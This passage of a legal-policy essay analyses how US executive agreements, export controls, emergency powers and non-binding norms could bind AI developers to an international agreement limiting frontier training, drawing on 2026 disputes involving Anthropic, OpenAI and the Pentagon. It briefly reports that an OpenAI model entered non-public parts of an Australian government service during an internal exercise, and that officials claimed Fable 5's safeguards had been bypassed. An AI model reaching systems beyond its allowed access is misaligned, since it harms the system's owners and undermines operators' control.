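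Congress has passed no law for or against training runs above 10^26 operations, so a president who agreed to clause 1 without Congress would probably be in the zone of twilight. A 1961 arms control statute could weaken the president's position. It bars officials from using any act of Congress to oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner," unless they do so by treaty or Congress passes further legislation. A cap on commercial developers is probably not a limit on armaments, but one that also covered models trained for the Pentagon might be.

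### What executive agreements have done to private parties

The government would point out that the Supreme Court has upheld several sole executive agreements that hurt private parties. The earliest of these cases began in 1918, when the Soviet government nationalised a Petrograd metalworks that had money on deposit with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. When President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government transferred its claims against Americans, including its claim to this deposit, to the United States as part of the same deal. Belmont's executors refused to pay, and the lower courts agreed with them, partly because New York's policy was not to enforce foreign confiscations. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the president could make the agreement without the Senate as part of recognising a foreign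 government, and that a state's policy could not block it.

*United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same agreement to the New York branch of a Russian insurance company. The state's insurance superintendent had paid the branch's domestic creditors and still held more than $1 million, which the state courts had told him to pay to foreign creditors. The Supreme Court ruled, five to two, that the federal government had the better claim to the money. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that agreements of this kind have a "similar dignity" to treaties under the Supremacy Clause.

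In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against an American engineering firm that was suing Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant. Dames & Moore had obtained court orders that held Iranian bank assets as security. In January 1981 the United States secured the release of the American hostages in Tehran by promising, among other things, to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. The president then canceled the holds on Iranian assets and suspended the lawsuits, and the Court upheld both actions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) authorized the president to cancel the holds. No statute authorized the president to suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had long accepted such settlements, of which presidents had made at least ten since 1952. Justice William Rehnquist stressed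 that the decision was narrow, and the Court left Dames & Moore free to seek compensation for a taking later.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the agreement helped companies. California required insurers to disclose details of policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could pursue unpaid claims. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany, which set up a foundation with 10 billion marks to pay such claims. The agreement's text did not override state law and only committed the federal government to use its best efforts to get states to respect the foundation. Five justices still struck down the California act because it interfered with the president's chosen policy. Four dissented, including Justices Scalia and Ginsburg.

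The federal government came closest to using an executive agreement to restrict an American business in a dispute over potatoes. In 1948 Canada agreed to let its farmers send the United States potatoes for planting but not for eating. Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia importer, accepted that condition in its contract but then sold a shipload to a grocery chain, and the government sued. In 1953 a federal appeals court ruled for the importer, holding the agreement void because the president had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court affirmed the result two years later for other reasons and has never decided whether the appeals court was right about the agreement.

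| Case | What the president's act did | New duty for a private company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Belmont* (1937) | Changed who could collect a bank deposit | No, the bank already owed the money |
| *Pink* (1942) | Put the federal government ahead of foreign creditors | No |
| *Capps* (1953) | Aimed to keep imported seed potatoes off the food market | The appeals court refused to enforce one |
| *Dames & Moore* (1981) | Moved claims against Iran to a tribunal abroad | No, though the company lost its lawsuit and its security |
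| *Garamendi* (2003) | Displaced a state disclosure law | No, it removed one |
| *Medellin* (2008) | Told state courts to reopen criminal cases | No, and the Court refused to enforce the order |

The last row concerns the memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to obey the international ruling in *Medellin*. The government argued that *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi* supported him. Chief Justice Roberts answered that those decisions rested on a "narrow and strictly limited authority" to settle claims, which Congress had accepted for generations, whereas nobody could name an earlier order of this kind to state courts. He also applied Jackson's test. When a treaty is not self-executing, it is up to Congress to make it domestic law, so a president who does so alone acts against the understanding on which the Senate consented. That put the memorandum in the group where Jackson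 considered presidential power weakest.

The developer has a fairly straightforward case against clause 1. In the agreements that the Court upheld, the president gave up or redirected claims that people already had, usually to end a dispute with another country. Clause 1 would forbid something that American law permits, and presidents have no long record of doing that through executive agreements that Congress silently approved. The sole executive agreement would bind the United States internationally, but on its own it would probably not bind the developer.

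State law is more vulnerable to these agreements. SB 53 requires the largest Californian developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a president agreed with China that both countries would keep such information confidential, the government could argue that the agreement overrides SB 53, citing *Garamendi*, which also concerned a Californian disclosure law. The state would reply that *Medellin* has since confined *Garamendi* to the settlement of claims. That reply seems sound, but lower courts still apply *Garamendi* to state laws that conflict with foreign policy, and a company that disliked SB 53 would have good reason to make the same argument as the government.

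### Approval by both houses

A president who doubts that 67 senators will vote for an AI treaty can seek a congressional-executive agreement instead. Because both houses approve it, the agreement falls in the group where Jackson considered presidential power strongest. Congress can put the ban, the penalties and the inspection rules in the bill that approves the agreement, which avoids the risk that the Senate consents to a treaty and the House then declines to pass the laws needed to carry it out.

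Congress has long used legislation in place of treaties. In 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 votes to 16, and the next year Congress annexed it by joint resolution. NAFTA passed the Senate in 1993 with 61 votes, short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. Opponents later sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the choice between a treaty and a statute a political question, at least for a trade agreement.

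Scholars disagree about whether Congress can always use this route. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that the constitutional rules had in effect changed in the 1940s. In 1945 the House passed a proposed amendment to replace the Senate's two-thirds vote with majorities in both houses. It got no further, but the Senate soon began to accept major agreements in that form. Laurence Tribe replied that constitutional text does not change because politicians find it inconvenient, and that the Treaty Clause would have little purpose if a president could ignore it at will. Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that Congress should use statutes for most agreements, partly because the House then shares responsibility for keeping them.

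The main obstacle to an AI agreement would be John Yoo's view that arms control needs a treaty, and practice on this is mixed. On the same day in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. The Senate consented to the treaty, while both houses approved the interim agreement by joint resolution. The 1961 arms control statute also allows either method. Tribe has the better reading of the text, because the Constitution mentions only one way to make such promises. But after Texas, NAFTA and the missile freeze, it is hard to imagine a court striking down an AI agreement that both houses had passed. Congress could also impose the same ban under its commerce power without any agreement, which lowers the risk further.

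Thirty-four senators can block a treaty. A majority of the House can block a bill, and under the Senate's usual rules, so can 41 senators by refusing to end debate. Congress has exempted some trade agreements from such delays and could write a similar rule for AI agreements.

### The summer of 2026

Presidents also act under statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. If one of those statutes covered clauses 1 and 2, a president could promise another government to enforce them and do so without going back to Congress. In June 2026 the Trump administration tested how far one such statute, on export controls, applies to the AI industry. The administration was not carrying out an international agreement, but the legal questions would be much the same if it had been.

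On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. On June 8 an article on Just Security argued that the president could not have required such a licence without a statute.

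Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and had approved its release. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or another new model, Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch off both models for everyone.

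Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the technique, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the technique as narrow. It said the weaknesses found with it were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

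On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then, according to DW, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to actively look for security problems. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

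OpenAI held back its own next model, GPT-5.6, without any such letter, after two White House offices asked it to give the model only to partners that the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released the model to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release.

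In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing without a statute, and that after what happened to Anthropic no developer could treat a government request as optional. He accepts that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal for an international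 agreement, since joint testing is impossible if a company has promised Washington not to show its model to other governments' inspectors.

### Was the order lawful?

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. No court ruled on the dispute, but it still shows how much the statute can be used to justify.

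Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had often sent chip exporters such letters about particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Commerce also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, a power that an export-control expert told the Miami Herald it had never used.

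The harder question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But someone who uses a model over the internet sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call that a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

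Commerce's one fairly good argument was that access to a model may in time give away much of what its weights contain. Competitors can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

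In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked for the legal basis and whether Commerce had followed the statute's procedures for consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a developer who sued would probably have to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside the statute or had violated the Constitution. *Reid* would matter again if Commerce defended a violation by citing a promise to a foreign government.

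An international agreement would have strengthened Commerce's position somewhat. The 2018 act lists fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations" among the purposes of export controls. A president who had agreed with other governments to keep certain models from spreading could therefore claim to be doing what Congress intended, though that purpose would not widen the definition of an export.

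### A model that never leaves the country

Suppose a developer carries out a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in Texas, in breach of clause 1. All its engineers are American citizens or permanent residents. It checks its customers' identities and sells only to Americans.

Export controls would reach almost nothing this developer does, because it has no foreign users and all its staff are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit the statute best, but a control on them would reach only staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Controls on outputs and access depend on a foreign user. The letter to Anthropic also required a licence for any "in-country" transfer, but the 2018 act uses that term for a change of user within a single foreign country, so the term does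 not cover a sale from Texas to Ohio.

Few real developers are like this. They hire researchers from all over the world and earn money abroad, so a threat to their exports can change what they do at home. Anthropic's American customers lost both models for more than two weeks because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A company that expected another such letter could fix that practical weakness. The June order also left Anthropic free to train whatever it liked. A licence system could make a developer test a model before offering it to foreigners, which would carry out part of clause 2, but it could not stop the training run that clause 1 forbids.

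The Biden administration had tried a version closer to clause 1 in January 2025, when it added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the control list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Even that rule only limited where the weights could go. It also exempted openly published weights, so a developer could have avoided it by releasing its model openly, which would be the worst result for an agreement to slow AI development.

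### Emergency powers and defence production

IEEPA, the statute behind the Iranian settlement, lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the reasoning as a distinction between regulating imports and taxing them, since the Constitution leaves taxation to Congress. Six justices agreed with this reasoning. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that required especially clear permission from Congress for so large a power,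 according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

Under the decision, a president cannot enforce clause 1 by charging a fee on each operation above the limit. The power to prohibit transactions remains, so a president could still try to block a foreign investment in a forbidden training run, or a foreign customer's contract for computing power. The act fits the Texan developer poorly, because the emergency must come largely from outside the United States and the property must involve a foreign interest, while the danger that clause 1 addresses would come from Texas. A government lawyer could answer that the emergency is a worldwide race to build such systems, and that the developer has foreign shareholders. Accepting both points would give the president power over nearly every large American company, so there is good reason to expect a judge to reject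 at least one. The act also forbids restrictions on "informational materials," and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, a model and its answers arguably qualify.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign connection, so it would apply to the Texan developer. It lets the president direct scarce materials and facilities to national defence, demand information about industry, and make companies fill defence orders first. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order relied on the power to demand information. Clause 1 requires such reports, and a future president could probably order them again for as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

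The Defense Production Act's main powers are for getting things made, so it is less suited to stopping a training run. A president might assign a developer's chips to military work, which would leave none for the forbidden run. But the act limits control over the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defence, a test that chips might meet. An order to leave the chips idle would be much harder to defend, since it would not supply the armed forces with anything. If a president gave that order anyway, the developer could argue, as the steel companies did in Youngstown, that Congress had provided certain emergency powers and that this was not one of them.

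Clause 2 faces an obstacle in a different provision of the same act. Officials could use the information power to obtain a developer's test results, and might be able to demand that it run particular tests. But the act generally forbids them to publish confidential information collected this way unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The statute is therefore a poor way to make a company tell the public how its model performed, though it gives the president a fair way to find out.

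## Non-binding norms and informal pressure

A president can avoid the Senate, the House and most lawsuits by making a non-binding arrangement. The understandings on AI that the United States reached with China in 2026 took this form. Such an arrangement gives the government no legal power over anyone, so there is no power for the rule in *Reid* to limit. The lawyers who defended Clarice Covert's court-martial could cite a binding agreement with Britain, but nobody could cite a non-binding arrangement as a source of authority. A Californian developer may lawfully ignore one.

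A developer that ignores a non-binding arrangement may still face consequences. Officials can write the arrangement's terms into contracts, state legislators can copy them into statutes, and people who sue the developer can use them as evidence. Officials can also pressure a company informally, though the First Amendment limits how far they can go.

### How lawyers tell the difference

Under international law, an agreement is binding if the governments meant it to create legal obligations. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording and the circumstances. Drafters of binding agreements usually write that the parties "shall" do something, and add clauses on when the agreement takes effect and how to leave it. In non-binding texts, they tend to call the governments "participants" and write what they "intend" to do or what "should" happen.

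On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate talks, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies, where earlier drafts had said "should." The organisers changed the word back as a clerical correction before the conference adopted the agreement by consensus. With "shall," the Obama administration might have needed the Senate's consent, which it had little hope of getting.

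Governments can also bind themselves without meaning to. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to make a legal commitment, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were a binding agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted. If a summit statement recorded that the American and Chinese presidents accepted a cap of 10^26 operations from a fixed date, China could argue that it bound the United States, whatever the White House called it. In American courts the statement would be a sole executive agreement at most, with the weaknesses of that form.

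Non-binding instruments are hard to count. A draft chapter of the American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, posted on The ALI Adviser, gives figures for American treaties and executive agreements but none for non-binding instruments. Two of its three main authors, Curtis Bradley and Oona Hathaway, had already tried to measure them with Jack Goldsmith in a 2023 article, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. They built two databases with more than 3,000 entries, covering joint statements and more formal non-binding agreements. They concluded that such instruments increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements, and that the executive branch had neither kept a central record of them nor reported them systematically to Congress. The best-known non-binding agreement is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Trump left in 2018 without asking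 Congress.

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the Secretary of State to report executive agreements to Congress, and amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the duty to some non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if a leader of the House or Senate foreign relations committee asks about it in writing. The State Department must also publish the text. The Act exempts instruments made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and its use of the word "instrument" suggests that purely spoken understandings may be exempt too. The Act imposes no duties on developers, but it may let their lawyers read what the government agreed to.

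### The understandings with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. It attributes this to both governments staffing the talks with generalist diplomats and security officials who had neither technical expertise nor authority over advanced models.

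Trump and Xi revived the idea in 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American fact sheet on their September summit in Washington. Its passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese announcement, contains the same two commitments but calls the subject artificial intelligence, although the White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence." The two governments seem to have agreed on the substance without signing a common text.

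Neither announcement mentions companies or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the same day, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, which China's public summary does not mention.

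EconoTimes also describes an incident that shows the difficulty. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. An American model had entered a foreign government's system, but not China's, and the damage was apparently small. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything that settles whether the United States should have told China.

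The channel puts indirect pressure on developers, because a government can only warn another about incidents it knows of. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. To use the channel promptly, federal officials would have to ask companies for faster reports, and most companies could refuse unless Congress acted.

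The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's wish that AI always remain under human control but mentions no agreement about military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted.

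The Shenzhen understanding rests largely on one official's account in a television interview, so it is weak evidence even of a political commitment. It places no obligations on companies. Military contracts for AI might one day include the principle, but the Pentagon has had its own directive since 2012 requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

### The Manchester Compact

The British proposal would ask much more of developers. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Burnham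 also wants to keep AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

For now this is one government's proposal, and no other country has to follow it. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham also raised his concerns directly with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

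American developers already accept some outside checks voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models. Asia Society points out that CAISI does not license models or control their release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the administration carried out the president's order on voluntary testing. If the United States joined the compact, independent experts could keep checking American models, but the public might not learn what they found.

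### What became of the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

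The promise to publish frameworks worked moderately well. By the summer of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published them. Some signatories missed the deadline and others published nothing, but none were penalized. The promise to stop has proved weaker. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and dropped the unconditional promise because it saw little benefit in stopping alone while its competitors continued.

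The commitments that legislators copied have survived best. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and the law leaves companies to decide whether to stop work on a model.

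### How a norm gains legal force at home

SB 53 could also give later norms legal effect, because it requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. If the AI Security Institute's standards became widely accepted, a Californian developer would have to address them in writing, even though no American legislator had voted on them. It would not have to adopt them. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead uses an incentive, offering a defence to companies that substantially comply with a risk-management guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar recognised framework.

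Federal contracts can work faster because an agency needs no new statute to choose what it buys. NIST's guide to protecting sensitive information on contractors' computers has no legal force of its own, but the Pentagon made compliance a term of its contracts. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity requirements. An agency could buy AI only from developers that tested each model, as clause 2 of the sample agreement requires.

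The government's power as a buyer has limits. In a 2013 case about grants to fight HIV, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require private organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding. The government may choose what to fund without gaining control over what recipients say elsewhere. An agency could therefore keep the research it funds confidential, but it would have trouble requiring a contractor to observe clause 4 in all its other work.

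A norm can also help someone who sues for negligence. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. Courts treat common practice and published standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. If a developer skipped tests that most of its competitors ran, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of negligence. The plaintiff would still have to prove that proper testing would have prevented the harm, and no one could sue for negligence over a training run that caused no harm.

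Companies face the most legal risk when they publish a promise and break it. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over deceptive statements to consumers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises. Statements about corporate responsibility can also create liability. Nike used press releases and letters to defend itself against accusations that it tolerated bad conditions in its suppliers' factories in Asia. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued, and in 2002 California's supreme court held that these statements could be commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

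A deception claim needs a specific statement that matters to customers. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, while "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is a factual claim that a prosecutor could check. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, faces much less legal risk than one that keeps the promise on its website and ignores it.

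Suppose the United States accepted the whole sample agreement as a non-binding arrangement and Congress did nothing.

| Clause | Likeliest route to a developer | What the developer risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No run above 10^26 operations | Terms of federal contracts and grants | Losing the contract or grant |
| 2. Test models and publish results | State disclosure laws and the developer's own promises | A suit by a state attorney general |
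| 3. Inspectors may enter | Voluntary access, or a contract term | Losing the contract, though inspectors still cannot enter without consent |
| 4. No publication on listed subjects | Secrecy terms in research contracts | Nothing, for research the developer funds itself |
| 5. An international body changes the limit | Technical standards that experts revise | Awkward evidence in a negligence case |

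The 20,000-chip developer described earlier could finish its run under this arrangement, even if the international body lowered the limit in the first week. Its greatest risk might be informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official.

### When a request becomes a threat

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. It sent notices to a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing publications it considered unsuitable for readers under 18. The commission could not ban or seize anything, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies.

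Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that its commission only gave advice. Justice Brennan answered that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The case matters for AI because the commission's notices, like a non-binding arrangement, had no legal force, but the Court still looked at how officials used them.

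*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial regulation. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's insurance and banking regulator, Maria Vullo, urged companies to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the NRA's allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress speech.

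To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The White House's request in June 2026 that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 would be a hard case. The public accounts mention no threat, but Commerce had forced Anthropic to switch off two models that same month, so any executive would have known what the government could do.

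Winning such a case may not bring damages. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from them because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Suing is even harder for people harmed indirectly. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a suit over officials' pressure on social media companies because the users who sued could not show that the pressure had caused the companies to remove their posts. A developer that was threatened directly would avoid that problem.

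The coercion cases also protect only speech. Suppose an official cites a non-binding arrangement with China, asks a laboratory to withdraw a paper on efficient training, and adds that the laboratory's export licence is under review. That looks much like the pressure in *Bantam Books*. The cases would help the laboratory much less if the official instead asked it to keep a training run below 10^26 operations, because a training run is probably conduct rather than speech.

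The laboratory would have to argue instead that the official was enforcing a rule nobody had formally adopted. Courts sometimes accept this argument. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit threw out a guidance document on pollution monitoring because the agency treated it as binding without adopting it as a regulation. The electricity companies in that case had a published document to challenge, but a telephone call gives a court much less to review. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also prefer not to sue.

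### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested these limits in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant mainly to keep out suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

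Although the government may choose its suppliers, it may not punish them for their opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a Kansas rubbish collector who said he had lost his county contract because he criticised the commissioners. The government can still win such a case by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

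In March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked the measures. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could have stopped using Claude, and she called punishing the company for drawing public attention to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." In August the court held that the designation before it was unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

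On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The law firm reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer shapes how its model behaves and may be able to change it later, so in principle it could restrict a system that soldiers relied on. Anthropic has denied that it could alter or switch off a model running on the military's classified systems. On October 13 it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

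The California court explains more convincingly why the Pentagon acted. Every developer can influence its own models, so that ability does not explain why the Pentagon singled out the developer that had publicly argued with it. The D.C. Circuit's decision nevertheless shows how much weight judges may give to a security reason, even one the government adopts during a dispute. If that ruling survives, officials who want to pressure a developer will have an incentive to describe their complaint as a supply-chain problem.

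International norms gave Anthropic no protection. Two months after the D.C. Circuit ruled, Bessent described an understanding with China that humans should be involved in major military actions, which is close to one of the assurances Anthropic had sought. Because the understanding is non-binding, a company could not use it to resist a designation. A developer that opposed such norms and exceeded a voluntary limit on training would be no safer. The First Amendment would protect its public criticism of the limit, but probably not the training run itself.
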